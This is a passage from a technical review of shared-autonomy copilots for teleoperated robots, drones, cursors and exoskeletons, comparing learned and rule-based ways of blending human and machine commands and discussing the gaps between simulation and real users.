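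| Nearest-neighbour | 0.87 / 0.85 / 0.16 | 0.95 / 0.90 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.55 / 0.00 | 0.86 / 0.46 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.81 |

These scores measure progress rather than success. For the gear and the peg, the score falls from 1 at the final position to 0 at a distance of 15 cm. A trial that ends 1.5 cm short still scores 0.90, although success requires ending within 2.5 mm, which corresponds to a score of about 0.98. An average of 0.93 could mean that 93% of trials scored 1 and the rest scored 0, or that every trial ended about a centimetre away. The nut scores are more informative because they measure how much of the turn remains, and they differ more between copilots.

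The main copilot raised every pilot's nut score, from 0.16 to 0.81 for the pilot used in its training and from 0.61 to 0.74 for the expert. It helped the cloned pilot much less, and that pilot's nut score reached only 0.21. The copilot reduced the expert's peg score from 0.99 to 0.93 and the laggy pilot's from 0.94 to 0.92. As with the block-pushing expert, a pilot who can already do the task has little room to improve and may do worse with help.

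The copilot trained with the cloned pilot did far worse. It cut the laggy pilot's peg score from 0.94 to 0.44 and made its own training pilot worse on all three tasks. Its peg score stayed between 0.40 and 0.46 with every pilot, which suggests it was holding the gripper away from the hole whatever the pilot did. Sha and colleagues think it rarely came near success in training and so learned to earn only the general reward. The cloned pilot was also worse to begin with, scoring 0.03 with the nut compared with 0.16 for the nearest-neighbour pilot, so its copilot would have had less chance to discover the success reward.

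The last cell of the table makes it unclear how much the person contributes. A surrogate that only replays recordings with added noise scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81 with the main copilot. The expert pilot, trained on runs of that surrogate and copilot together, scored 0.99 on both the gear and the peg with no copilot. Sha and colleagues wanted to avoid needing an autonomous expert because, they argue, teleoperation is often no longer the bottleneck once one exists. At least in simulation, where the positions of the parts are known exactly, their method produced such an expert for two of the three tasks. Replaying recorded commands on the real arm with the copilot running would show how much live human control still adds.

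### Why diffusion did badly with the nut

The diffusion copilot trained on expert data never scored above 0.34 on the nut, although a diffusion policy trained on the same kind of data scored 0.61 alone. Guidance from that expert pilot reduced the score to 0.28. To tighten a nut, the gripper has to keep turning about one axis with the right pressure, and small deviations can jam the thread or lose the grip. Sha and colleagues argue that when the pilot's commands are poor, guidance can pull actions away from the ones that work.

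This doesn't fully explain the result with the expert pilot, whose commands should have been good. The pilot and the copilot may have been at different points in the movement, for example with one turning the nut while the other was still lining it up. A motion halfway between the two might do neither. The diffusion copilot learned only what expert actions look like, whereas a residual copilot can learn to avoid such combinations because its reward depends on the combined effect of its correction and the pilot's command.

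Wan, Lai and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to copilots of this kind in *DexFLEX*. Two finger motions can be equally plausible and equally close to the user's command, even though only one keeps hold of the object. Their copilot generates several candidate motions, predicts how each would affect the contacts between the fingers and the object, and chooses among them with a learned score.

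But their results also show that diffusion copilots can help with a nut. They tested DexterityGen's method on a real robot hand, with 20 attempts per task by two operators. In the nut task, the success rate was 30% without help, 55% with the diffusion copilot and 80% with their own. The diffusion copilot also improved on unaided control in all five other tasks, so its failure in the assembly study does not rule out diffusion copilots in general.

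Several features of the assembly study put the diffusion copilots at a disadvantage:

- One of them learned from less than five minutes of human recordings per task, even though the method assumes that its demonstrations show good behaviour.
- The other had a few hundred thousand steps of expert data per task, compared with ten million for the lander copilot and ten billion for DexterityGen.
- The best guidance strength varies between pilots, as Yin and colleagues found, but the table gives only one score for each pairing.
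- The expert data and three of the five test pilots derive from the main residual copilot's own runs, so these pilots probably visit states that this copilot handles well.

Both diffusion copilots also scored nearly the same whichever pilot they assisted, which suggests that the guidance was too weak to convey much of the pilot's intent or that the copilots' own errors largely determined the scores. Neither used the partial noising from 2023, so the table provides little evidence about that method.

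### Better recordings for training other robots

People also use teleoperation to record demonstrations for robots that will later work alone. Sha and colleagues tested whether the copilot makes these recordings more useful. They trained diffusion policies to do the gear task from camera images, using the successful attempts of five randomly chosen participants, and gave each policy 20 trials.

| Training data | Grasps | Insertions |
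|---|---|---|
| Same number of attempts, without copilot | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Same number of attempts, with copilot | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Same number of successes, without copilot | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Same number of successes, with copilot | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

In the first comparison, the copilot could have helped simply by producing more successful attempts to learn from. In the second, both policies learned from 34 successful demonstrations, according to the project page, so the difference must come mainly from how people performed the task. People working alone often succeeded only after large corrections, sudden recoveries or accidental contact, while the assisted attempts were more alike in approach and timing.

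A study by He and colleagues helps explain this result. It used 30 demonstrations, close to the 34 here, and found that such policies mostly replay their training sequences. A policy that replays a clumsy recovery will make the same movement even when there is nothing to recover from.

With 20 trials each, the gap between 11 insertions and 1 is too large to attribute to luck in the trials, though the study covers only one task and a small group of participants. The assisted recordings contain the copilot's skill as well as the person's, and the copilot learned that skill through reinforcement learning in a simulator built for this task. The new policy may therefore have learned partly from the copilot. Researchers could test whether the human part of the demonstrations matters by training another policy on runs of the copilot with its surrogate pilot and comparing the two policies.

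## Learning how much to blend, or setting it by rule

The assembly copilot learned its corrections, but its designers fixed the scale that limits the size of each correction. In other systems, a network learns how much the machine should contribute at each moment. Several recent systems instead calculate this contribution with a one-line formula.

### The best weight in a simple case

Suppose the user wants a device to go to either +1 or −1. The user's command u is the goal plus random noise with mean zero and variance s². The machine assigns probability b to the goal being +1, and it proposes the command +1. With policy blending, the device carries out (1 − γ)u + γ.

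If the goal is +1, the error is (1 − γ) times the noise. If the goal is −1, the machine also pulls the device 2γ in the wrong direction. The expected squared error is therefore

(1 − γ)²s² + 4γ²(1 − b)

Raising γ reduces the effect of the noise but makes a wrong guess more costly. The total is smallest at

γ = s²/(s² + 4(1 − b))

With s² = 1, the best weight is 0.83 at b = 0.95 and 0.38 at b = 0.6. A steadier user should get less help. At b = 0.95, reducing s² to 0.25 lowers the best weight from 0.83 to 0.56.

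The table shows the expected squared error for s² = 1.

| Weight γ | Machine is right 95% of the time | Machine is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.14 |

A fixed weight of 0.5 is almost as good as the best weight when the machine is right 60% of the time, and it removes 70% of the error when the machine is right 95% of the time. Overconfidence does more harm than fixing the weight at 0.5. A machine that puts its accuracy at 95% when it is right only 60% of the time would set the weight to 0.83 and give worse results than no help. A weight that varies with b can therefore beat a fixed one only if b is fairly accurate.

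The formula also requires s² and assumes that the harm from an error grows with the square of its size. A designer rarely knows any of this for motion near an obstacle or a fragile cup, which is the main reason to learn the weight.

### Decision points and budgets

Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, trained a network to combine a user's commands with those of a simulated robot arm. For each object on a table, an existing policy outputs a direction of movement. If these directions agree, or one object is clearly the most likely goal, the robot can help. If they diverge, perhaps because the arm could pass an obstacle on either side, the arm is at a decision point and the user should choose.

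The researchers wrote this principle into the reward. At a decision point, the network loses reward for departing from the user's command. Elsewhere, it loses reward for departing from the policy for the user's true goal, which the program looks up after the attempt. It also gains 10 for reaching the goal and loses 10 for hitting the obstacle. The researchers trained the network with DDPG, a forerunner of the TD3 algorithm used in the drone copilots.

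The tests used only simulated users, each making 15 attempts. A user who steered straight at the goal hit the obstacle twice with help and seven times without it. A user who misjudged the goal's position succeeded eight times with help and three times without. Noisy users succeeded 14 times with or without help. A network trained without the decision-point term succeeded less often with every user. So the designers decided when the robot should yield, and the network learned how to act on that decision.

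Tan and colleagues, who penalized each override in the lander game, also tried a hard budget, in which the designer sets the maximum number of interventions per flight. The network's input includes how many remain, and once they run out, every pilot command passes unchanged. The budget guarantees a limit, which their penalties do not. But it did no better than the 2018 rule with three of the simulated pilots, and it did very badly with the laggy pilot, whose long flights needed a larger budget. The fixed penalty worked better. In the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, it brought a pilot with random errors close to the best achievable score while overriding only 21% of the pilot's actions.

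### Intervening only when it helps every goal

A budget or a fixed penalty treats all overrides the same, whether they prevent a crash or merely annoy the user. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* argues that only unnecessary overrides should be penalized. Its copilot overrides the user only when doing so is better for every possible goal, so the blending weight is always 0 or 1.

In the example above, this copilot would replace a command of 1.5 with +1, because +1 is closer to both goals. It would let a command of 0 through, because 0 is closer to −1 than +1 is. It would let 0 through even if it assigned a 95% probability to the goal being +1, because the rule doesn't take into account how likely each goal is.

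The paper proves that the rule does not worsen a near-optimal user's performance, and that a very unskilled user does at least as well with it as the copilot would alone. The proof covers only these two extremes and relies on accurate values for each action.

Eight people played Lunar Lander without knowing which method was running:

| Outcome | Alone | Copilot always active | Copilot with the IDA rule |
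|---|---|---|---|
| Landed at the site | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

The same diffusion copilot ran in both assisted conditions, so the rule accounts for the difference between them. The always-active copilot prevented more crashes, but it often kept people from landing or took them to the wrong place. The extra crashes under the rule may come from its values, which hold only if an expert flies from the next step on. A fast descent can look acceptable because an expert could recover from it, even though a novice could not.

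The rule also did better than the fixed penalty in simulation, where both used the same kind of network. A noisy pilot succeeded on 83% of flights with the rule and 58% with the penalty, and a laggy pilot succeeded on 96% with the rule and 76% with the penalty. As a next step, the paper suggests giving more weight to more likely goals.

### Training the goal estimate and the weight together

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) uses the goals' probabilities to set a continuous weight, γ. Its method, BRACE, has one part that estimates the goal and another that chooses γ. A separately trained expert policy supplies the machine's proposal.

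The goal estimator starts with equal probabilities and updates them after every command, as in the example of the two cups. It treats a command as less likely for a goal if the command points away from that goal or has the wrong strength:

P(u | goal) ∝ e^(−10 · cost), where cost = 0.7 × angle error + 0.3 × strength error

If a push is 0.2 radians off the direction to one of two goals and 0.5 radians off the direction to the other, with the right strength for both, the costs are 0.14 and 0.35. That one push would therefore raise the first goal's probability from 0.5 to 0.89, but the program smooths these changes over time. On recorded cursor movements, its best guess of the goal was right 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 91.2% of the time halfway.

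A second network receives these probabilities, along with the state and the distances to obstacles, and outputs γ. Training has two phases:

1. The goal estimator learns alone from 1,968 recorded movements with known goals.
2. Both parts learn with a simulated user. Proximal policy optimization improves the choice of γ, while an older algorithm, REINFORCE, adjusts the goal estimator so that beliefs followed by high returns become more likely. Predicting the goal correctly still counts, but its share of the training objective shrinks over time.

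The goal estimator and the controller are trained together because some mistakes about the goal matter more than others. Confusing two neighbouring targets does little harm in open space. In a narrow passage, too much uncertainty about the goal could make the machine reduce its help where the user needs it most. Farhadi and colleagues found that an estimator trained alone could have well-calibrated probabilities and still cause the controller to intervene at the wrong times.

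In the simple case, if b is accurate, the formula already gives the best weight, and distorting b can only make it worse. This suggests that adjusting the estimate to suit the controller helps only if the estimate is inaccurate or the controller uses it poorly. Both are likely in a real system, but improving the controller might work as well.

The reward also determines much of what the network learns. Near the predicted target, the terms that depend directly on γ are

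2.5γp − 1.5γ²

where p is the probability of the likeliest goal. This is highest at γ = 0.83p, so a machine that is 90% sure would choose a weight of 0.75. Far from any target, the reward penalizes all assistance. In the study with people, the average weight began at 0.28 and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer, and the later figure is close to what these two terms would produce alone. Other terms reward progress and penalize collisions, so the network can still learn to help more near obstacles. But the designers largely specified the general pattern, in which assistance grows with confidence and proximity.

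### What the two theorems cover

One of the paper's theorems states that the best weight falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as constraints, such as nearby obstacles, become tighter. The simple case agrees with the part about certainty. The proof makes three main assumptions:

- Performance varies smoothly with γ and curves downward around a peak.
- More assistance helps more when it serves the true goal than it does on average across all the goals.
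- Assistance becomes more valuable as constraints tighten.

The last assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion about constraints. The assumption about the peak can fail when the user and the machine would pass an obstacle on different sides, because only low and high weights are then safe. A small change in belief could then make the best weight jump between low and high.

The other theorem compares a weight based on all the goals' probabilities with a weight chosen for the most likely goal alone. According to the theorem, the advantage of using all the probabilities grows with the square of the differences in the help each goal requires. Suppose two goals have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and require weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the loss grows with the squared distance from the right weight. The best compromise is 0.56, which is 0.24 below the weight for the more likely goal. If the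 goals require weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the best compromise is 0.52, which is only 0.08 below, and the advantage is one ninth as large. The theorem's formula measures the loss from not knowing the goal, rather than the difference between the two methods, but the quadratic pattern holds in this example.

A separately trained estimator could also pass all its probabilities to the blending network and gain the same advantage, so this theorem does not show that the two parts should be trained together.

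### BRACE in three tests

Only one of the three evaluations involved real people. Twelve participants used a game controller to steer a cursor past obstacles to a target, and completed 4,320 trials in total. They used BRACE, IDA, the 2018 deep Q-learning copilot, and a version in which they set the weight themselves. Path efficiency measures how direct the route was.

| Condition | Success | Time | Path efficiency |
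|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.44 s | 0.43 |
| Weight set by the participant | 86.8% | 4.50 s | 0.82 |
| 2018 copilot | 89.8% | 5.62 s | 0.75 |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s | 0.63 |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s | 0.89 |

The paper's headline gains over IDA, 6.3% in success rate and 41% in path efficiency, are relative. In absolute terms, the success rate rose by 5.8 percentage points. IDA had the least direct paths of the assisted conditions, and the gain in path efficiency over the 2018 copilot was smaller, at 19%.

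BRACE showed participants which goal it had inferred and how much it was helping. IDA and the 2018 copilot don't explicitly estimate the goal, so this display could explain some of BRACE's advantage.

In a simulated task with a two-jointed arm, the pilot was an expert with random noise added to its commands. BRACE reached 4.8 goals per minute, compared with 3.7 for IDA and 2.4 for the pilot alone. This task favours blending, because mixing a noisy command with an expert's action reduces the noise, whereas IDA either accepts or replaces the whole command.

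In the last test, a simulated arm had to put a cube into one of three similar bins without hitting obstacles. BRACE succeeded on 86% of attempts, the 2018 copilot on 74% and IDA on 68%. IDA's caution was probably a disadvantage here, since an action that moves the cube toward one bin is rarely the best one for the other two.

Farhadi and colleagues also tested joint training. Success was 81.5% when the goal estimator stayed fixed after its own training, and 94.9% when the estimator and the blending network continued to learn together. Another test makes this large difference harder to interpret. When they gave every goal equal probability, leaving the blending network with no estimate, the average time was 3.96 seconds, compared with 4.13 seconds with the fixed estimator. An estimator that is usually right by the halfway point should be more useful than none, so something else may have made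 the fixed version perform worse.

In a maze with 15 possible goals, the advantage over a baseline with a fixed estimator grew with uncertainty about the goal, as the theory predicts. Success improved by 1.1% when the goal was fairly clear and by 13.1% when many goals were plausible.

None of these comparisons included a simple formula that raises γ with the probability of the most likely goal. Such a formula was an obvious candidate, since the reward favours γ = 0.83p near a target. The results therefore show that BRACE works well, but not how much of the benefit comes from learning the weight.

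### A learned prediction with a fixed formula

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Trajectron V3*, combine a learned model of the user with a formula for the weight. Their network trained on 568,277 simulated grasping movements. It predicts the velocity the user probably wants and gives a variance v for that prediction. For movement in one direction, the weight is then

γ = s²/(s² + v)

where s² is the variance of the input device. This is the formula from the simple case, with v in place of 4(1 − b). The network also keeps different possible manoeuvres separate and uses the command to judge which is likeliest, so it does not have to average a route to the left with one to the right.

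Twenty-one novices used a game controller to make a real arm grasp objects from a specified side. They succeeded on 86.9% of attempts with the system and 78.6% without it, a difference of seven attempts out of 84. They also gave significantly fewer joystick commands with it, partly because the arm continues alone when the user stops steering, unless it is close to an object.

In one case, a user wanted to grasp a pill bottle from the left, but the network predicted a grasp from above. Each time the user tried to change the arm's position, the system pulled it back. The network had learned from a motion planner rather than from people, so it could assign high confidence to a movement the user did not want. The formula then gave the machine a large weight instead of a small one.

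### Three rules for a pretrained robot model

A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models can do many tasks but often fail when objects are in unfamiliar places. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, let a person correct such a model while it runs. They leave the model unchanged and set the weight with one of three rules:

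- Takeover: γ is 0 whenever the user gives a command.
- Equal blending: γ is 0.5 whenever the user gives a command.
- Similarity: γ = 1/(1 + e^(−6c)), where c is the cosine of the angle between the user's command and the model's.

With the similarity rule, γ is 0.998 if the two commands point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0.002 if they are opposite. A user can therefore regain control by pushing in the opposite direction to the model's command. Under all three rules, the model has full control when the user lets go. A separate rule for the gripper temporarily stops the model from reversing the user's choice to open or close it.

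Fourteen able-bodied people tried the rules in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real arm, which they watched through a webcam. The table shows the success rates.

| Setting | Model alone | Person alone | Takeover | Equal blending | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| Real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |

Participants gave commands less than half of the time, yet the combination did much better than either the person or the model alone in most cases. The exception was equal blending in simulation, where one task required people to keep steering against the model, and equal and opposite commands cancel out. No single rule was best in both settings.

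On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, the model completed 91.3% of subtasks alone. With the similarity rule and an experienced operator, it completed 94.9%, and the operator gave input on 13.7% of steps. The number of five-task sequences completed in full rose from 19 to 23 out of 30. The operator alone completed 47.4% of subtasks within the normal time limit, and 86.8% when given three times as long.

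A man with quadriplegia who was very experienced with robot arms also tested the rules at home. They reduced his completion times, but he preferred to steer without help. On the real arm, he reported a lower workload when he was in full control.

### Blending to collect better corrections

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, use a designed weight for a different purpose. To improve a robot policy, a person often watches it work and takes over when it makes a mistake, and the policy then trains on these corrections. Smith and colleagues blend the person's correction with the policy's action instead of letting the person take over completely. The weight is

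γ = f(S) · f(C), where f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(x − M − 0.5)))

S is the similarity between the two commands, measured as in SAPS. C is the policy's confidence, which falls when the camera images differ from those in its training data. M is the strength of the person's push, from 0 to 1. The program calculates separate weights for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, and smooths them over time.

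When the two commands agree and the policy is fully confident, S and C are both 1. A light push of 0.2 then gives γ = 0.91, a push of 0.5 gives 0.25, and a full push gives almost zero. The person can take control by pushing harder or in a different direction.

The main results measure how well the policy later worked alone. After five rounds of corrections by experienced operators, the policy trained with blending scooped almonds successfully on 50% of attempts, compared with 15% for the policy trained with full takeovers. For putting a can in a cupboard, the rates were 70% and 40%. Each rate comes from 20 attempts. Fourteen novices also completed the tasks faster with blending than with takeovers, but their workload ratings did not clearly differ. The novices' corrections improved the policies less than the experienced operators' did.

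The details of the formula seem to matter less than blending itself. On a simulated coffee-making task, policies reached 5% success after three rounds of full takeovers, 15% with a fixed weight of 0.5 and 27% with the whole formula. Versions without one of its three ingredients reached 16% to 22%. The formula's clearest advantage was that the robot closely followed a correction after 0.20 seconds, compared with 1.15 seconds for the fixed weight. This faster response is a good reason to use the formula with people, regardless of its effect on training.

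### When the user objects

Simple rules can work well with a strong policy because a user's decision to intervene is evidence that the policy is wrong. Suppose a policy is right 95% of the time, and the user intervenes 80% of the time when it is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. When the user intervenes, the policy is right only 54% of the time. In the simple case with s² = 1, the best weight falls from 0.83 to 0.35. A strong policy should therefore have most of the control until the user objects and much less afterwards. The takeover and similarity rules do roughly this without estimating probabilities.

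A better weight can also add little when the policy is strong. On CALVIN, perfect arbitration could have added at most 8.7 percentage points, and the similarity rule added 3.6. Learning the weight would have required a surrogate pilot and a suitable reward, which is a lot of work for a model meant to do many tasks. With a rule, an engineer can check in advance what the robot will do with any pair of commands, and a user can quickly learn that pushing back restores control. But Zhou and colleagues did not tell participants which rule was active, so their study does not show how much knowing the rule helps.

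A rule's constants can also be calibrated from data. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) sets its thresholds for switching control using successful demonstrations that the policy has not trained on. The designer chooses a share, such as 5%, and the program sets each threshold so that this share of the moments in those demonstrations would fall outside it. A share is easier to understand than a cut-off on a raw score, although the result is still a mode switch.

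These rules give less protection to a user who is slow to object. In SAPS, letting go of the stick gives the model full control even if the model is steering toward the wrong goal, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when the model is confidently wrong. Blending two safe commands can still cause a collision. BRACE can reduce its help while the goal is unclear and increase it near obstacles, which the SAPS rules do not take into account. But it needs a list of possible goals and an expert policy that can reach them, which are hard to provide for everything a person might want to do in a kitchen.

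## What is lost between simulation and real users

A copilot trained in simulation can go wrong when a person uses it, because the simulated device or the simulated user may have behaved differently from the real one. The table lists what each system trained on and who tested it afterwards.

| System | Simulator | Simulated user | Real hardware | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 lander copilot | The game itself | None; training continued with each participant | None | 12, average age 24 |
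| 2018 quadrotor copilot | A point mass without noise or outside forces | None; training continued with each participant | Parrot AR-Drone 2 | 4 |
| 2020 residual copilot | Lander game; quadrotor with small gusts | Networks cloned from 9 and 14 novices | None | 16 for each device |
| Drone-landing copilots | Drone, depth camera and platforms | Program with adjustable skill and habits | None at first, then a real drone | 33 in web browsers, then 28 and 29 with the real drone |
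| Cursor copilot | Cursor task | Presumably a surrogate, given the length of training | EEG cap and screen | 4, one of them paralysed |
| 2024 hip exoskeleton | Device, straps and a body with 208 muscles | The same body, imitating one person's movements | 3.2 kg exoskeleton | 8 able-bodied people per activity |
| Later hip exoskeletons | Device and a body with muscles | A body that learns to walk | Several exoskeletons | 3 to 8 per study, none with an impaired gait |
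| Assembly copilot | Arm and parts, tuned to recorded movements | Commands looked up in under five minutes of recordings | xArm 7 robot arm | 16 male students, 12 of them novices |

Two of these projects come close to measuring one gap at a time. The 2020 lander copilot had no device gap, because people played the same game it had trained in. With the copilot's help, cloned pilots reached the site on 0.3% of flights and people on 90%, so the whole difference comes from the simulated user. This error did no harm here, because people flew better than their clones once the copilot kept the lander stable.

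In the second drone-landing study, the simulated pilot landed the real drone 49 times out of 50, and people did almost as well over ten assisted landings each. Neither the switch to a real drone nor the switch to human pilots lowered performance much in those landings. In the assembly study, the researchers went straight from a simulated user in the simulator to people on the real arm, so a failure there could come from either switch.

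### Errors in the simulated device

In the assembly study, *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha and colleagues combined four remedies: they calibrated the simulator against recorded movements, randomized its parameters, let the arm yield on contact, and limited how far the joint targets could move in one step. They also calculated the gripper's speed the same way in the simulator and on the real arm, from successive positions with fast fluctuations filtered out, so that the copilot would not train on cleaner readings than it later received.

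Solid parts in a simulation can sink slightly into each other, which matters when the clearance is less than a millimetre. The program therefore repeats its position calculation 192 times per step to reduce the overlap.

Sha and colleagues did not test the copilot with any of these remedies removed. Their results show that the combination was good enough for three tasks, but not which parts of it mattered. The limit on joint steps also applied when people worked without the copilot, so comparing the two conditions does not show the limit's effect.

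Randomization has the best evidence, although that evidence covers sensor readings and not whole systems. The drone copilot's depth estimates and the torques in *UniExo* were both worse on real recordings when the researchers trained without the artificial variations.

Luo and colleagues also credit randomization for their controller's transfer to different wearers. Their tests with people can't isolate the effect of randomization, because they compared the finished controller only with an unpowered device and with no device. The simulated wearer was 170 cm tall and weighed 72 kg. They describe randomizing the wearer's muscle strength and the device's properties, but not body size.

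A low-level controller can absorb some errors before they reach the user. In the 2024 exoskeleton, the network's output is a target angle, which the program smooths and converts to a torque:

torque = 50 × (target angle − measured angle) − 14.14 × speed of rotation

When the target is 0.1 radians ahead of a motionless joint, the motor applies 5 Nm of torque, which decreases as the joint approaches the target. If a real leg moves faster than the simulated one, the torque therefore drops without any change in the network's output.

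This loop can't correct errors in what it measures. In the transition test, the motors sometimes worked against the leg's motion for 0.04 to 0.08 seconds at a time. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the soft straps, which keep the motion sensors from following the thigh exactly. Straps and flesh also change the force that reaches the leg. In one experiment described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, the straps and flesh absorbed about 55% of the device's work while the load was building up and returned most of it later, which delayed the help at the ankle. Choi and colleagues had to raise their motors' output by half to make up for losses in the straps, and they could only do this calibration on the real device.

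Limits on commanded motion protect people from any remaining error. The third drone study clearly needed its safety system, but mainly because pilots flew in the wrong direction, so the many interventions are weak evidence of how accurate the simulated drone was.

### A wheelchair that could not tip

*Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, November 2026) describes a humanoid robot that lifts a medical mannequin out of a hospital bed and lowers it into a wheelchair. Nobody steers the robot, and the person it is meant to carry would give it no commands, so this is not shared autonomy. But the robot's policy was trained entirely in simulation, and the paper lists what went wrong in the transfer to hardware in more detail than most papers do.

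The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, so no push could tip it over. Some policies learned to push on it with large forces, which helped them place the body but would have tipped over a real chair. A real chair can tip under a fairly small force. If it weighs 15 kg and tips about a point 0.25 m to the side of its centre of mass, gravity resists with a moment of 15 × 9.8 × 0.25, or about 37 Nm, so a horizontal push of roughly 41 newtons at a height of 0.9 m is enough.

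Training varied the positions of objects, but the chair was immovable in every version of the simulation. Randomization compensates for inaccurate parameter values, so a wider range of positions or friction values would not have added the missing motion.

Miller and colleagues solved the problem by enlarging the chair's collision shapes in the simulator. The simulated robot then touched the chair earlier than it would in reality, so the same movement no longer touched the real chair. Simulating a chair that could tip would have addressed the cause, and the policy might then have learned how much contact is safe. Keeping the robot clear of the chair is simpler, but it leaves less room to move in a tight space.

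The robot's low-level controller was another source of error. The simulator used an ideal formula to turn target angles into torques, but the real controller used an equation the researchers did not know. The joints followed their commands with only a small lag, but the torques differed substantially. This mismatch grew with speed, so the researchers replayed the movements at a third of the original rate. Most copilots can't slow movements down this way, because the person sets the pace.

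The researchers also copied one of the real robot's limits into the simulator. The robot makes an emergency stop if its balance point on the floor leaves a square 12 cm wide, so in training this ended the attempt and subtracted 1,000 points from the reward. Other stops, triggered by limits on torque and joint error, remained frequent while the robot was lowering the mannequin, and they could not overcome them.

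The physical trials used a 15 kg mannequin and replayed movements recorded in the simulator. The same recording sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. In simulation, policies trained with random pushes of 300 to 500 newtons on the body learned to hold the body more tightly. A recording can't react to a push or a slip, so the trials did not test whether the policy's reactions carry over to the real robot.

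### How a copilot changes its user

Unlike the weight of a wheelchair, a user's behavior changes, partly because of the copilot. The copilot's help takes the device to places the user would not have reached alone. The user sees the device respond differently and gives different commands. The surrogate pilot was modeled on people steering alone, or on assumptions about them, so it no longer describes this user. The copilot's help then suits the way the person used to behave.

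People can change how they fly within minutes of getting assistance. In Reddy and colleagues' 2018 quadrotor study, people flying alone gave commands at a steady rate throughout the flight. With the copilot, they gave commands mainly at the start, while they aimed the camera, and then left the flying to the copilot. In the second drone-landing study, people became faster and less careful within ten assisted landings.

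In the assembly study, participants were told to focus on coarse movements and let the copilot correct small errors of position and angle, but the surrogate came from recordings of people who had to make those corrections themselves. Sha and colleagues assume that people choose from the same set of movements with and without help. They name this as a limitation and suggest updating the surrogate while people use the system.

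Updating could create a new problem. Suppose a user working alone removes 80% of the remaining error at each step and considers that good enough. A copilot trained with an accurate surrogate of this user learns to remove the other 20%. The user then notices that less effort gives the same result as before and drops to 60%. Together they again remove 80%, so the copilot has saved the user effort without improving accuracy.

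If the designers refit the surrogate and train again, the new copilot removes 40%. The user drops to 40%, and the next copilot removes 60%. After five rounds of training, the copilot does everything. Each surrogate was accurate when the designers fitted it, but the user and the training had different target totals. Real users won't follow this rule so neatly, and many would object well before the fifth round. Still, a designer who updates the surrogate should also track how much the user contributes, because judged by accuracy alone, every round would look like an improvement.

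The 2018 lander copilot did not need a surrogate because it trained further with each participant. This training uses real behaviour, but from a person who is still getting used to the copilot. Reddy and colleagues thought an explicit model of how users adapt might improve the training. It might also help establish whether the process converges at all.

### What each surrogate gets wrong

The simulated noisy and laggy experts know how to fly and where to go, and their errors are random, so they partly cancel out. A pilot that takes a random action 30% of the time still gives the right command most of the time, and the copilot can infer its goal from a few seconds of commands. A novice who misjudges the distance to a platform by 2 m repeats the same error at every step, so more commands only make the copilot more certain of the wrong goal. Many of the drone pilots' errors were of this kind.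 Random errors do help by taking the copilot into many different situations.

Simulated novices cloned from recordings make the right kinds of mistakes, but only in situations that the recordings contain. Recordings of lander crashes contain little slow flight near the ground, but a good copilot keeps the lander in that state most of the time. As the copilot improves, the clone therefore faces more situations that its training data doesn't cover.

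A varied population of simulated pilots, as in the drone-landing studies, keeps the copilot from depending on one style of flying. It is also the easiest surrogate to fix, because the designer can add a trait when a test with people shows that one is missing. But it covers only the traits the designer thought of. The first population was about twice as accurate without help as the people it represented, and the second had no trait that made pilots grow careless.

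Apart from the added noise, retrieved recordings are commands that a person really gave, but in response to a different situation. The assembly surrogate, for instance, carries on when a part jams. Five minutes of recordings also contain few of the ways sixteen people might do the task.

For exoskeletons, a simulated body usually stands in for the user. *Reinforcement Learning and Control of a Lower Extremity Exoskeleton for Squat Assistance* (2021) simulates squatting with a wearer whose muscles resist being stretched but never contract. According to the paper, this is the harder case for the device, because a person with good muscle control would probably keep the forces on the straps low. That is plausible for someone who knows the device well, but a beginner may push at the wrong moment, which a passive body never does.

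*Robot Trajectron V2* gives three reasons why people's intentions are hard to predict. They may take any of several routes to the same goal. Past experience affects what they do now, as when a driver becomes more cautious after an accident. And they perform better when focused and worse when tired. Some of the simulated pilots in the drone studies capture a little of the effect of past experience, since they push harder after a recent disagreement with the copilot. None of the surrogate pilots has a term for fatigue.

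No study in the table gave the same people copilots trained with all of these surrogates. The gear-meshing test came closest, and novices in it did better with the copilot trained on retrieved recordings than with the one trained on a clone. Rankings based on simulated test pilots are much weaker evidence, because people can do far better than their clones.

### Longer use and the end of assistance

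Most of the tests took place in a single visit. The cursor study, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, ran five sessions per participant, over five weeks for the paralysed participant and one to two weeks for the others. That is long enough for people to learn, but the decoder also kept adjusting during use, and the researchers recalibrated the paralysed participant's network on two separate days. Any change from the first session to the last would therefore reflect both the person's learning and the changes to the system.

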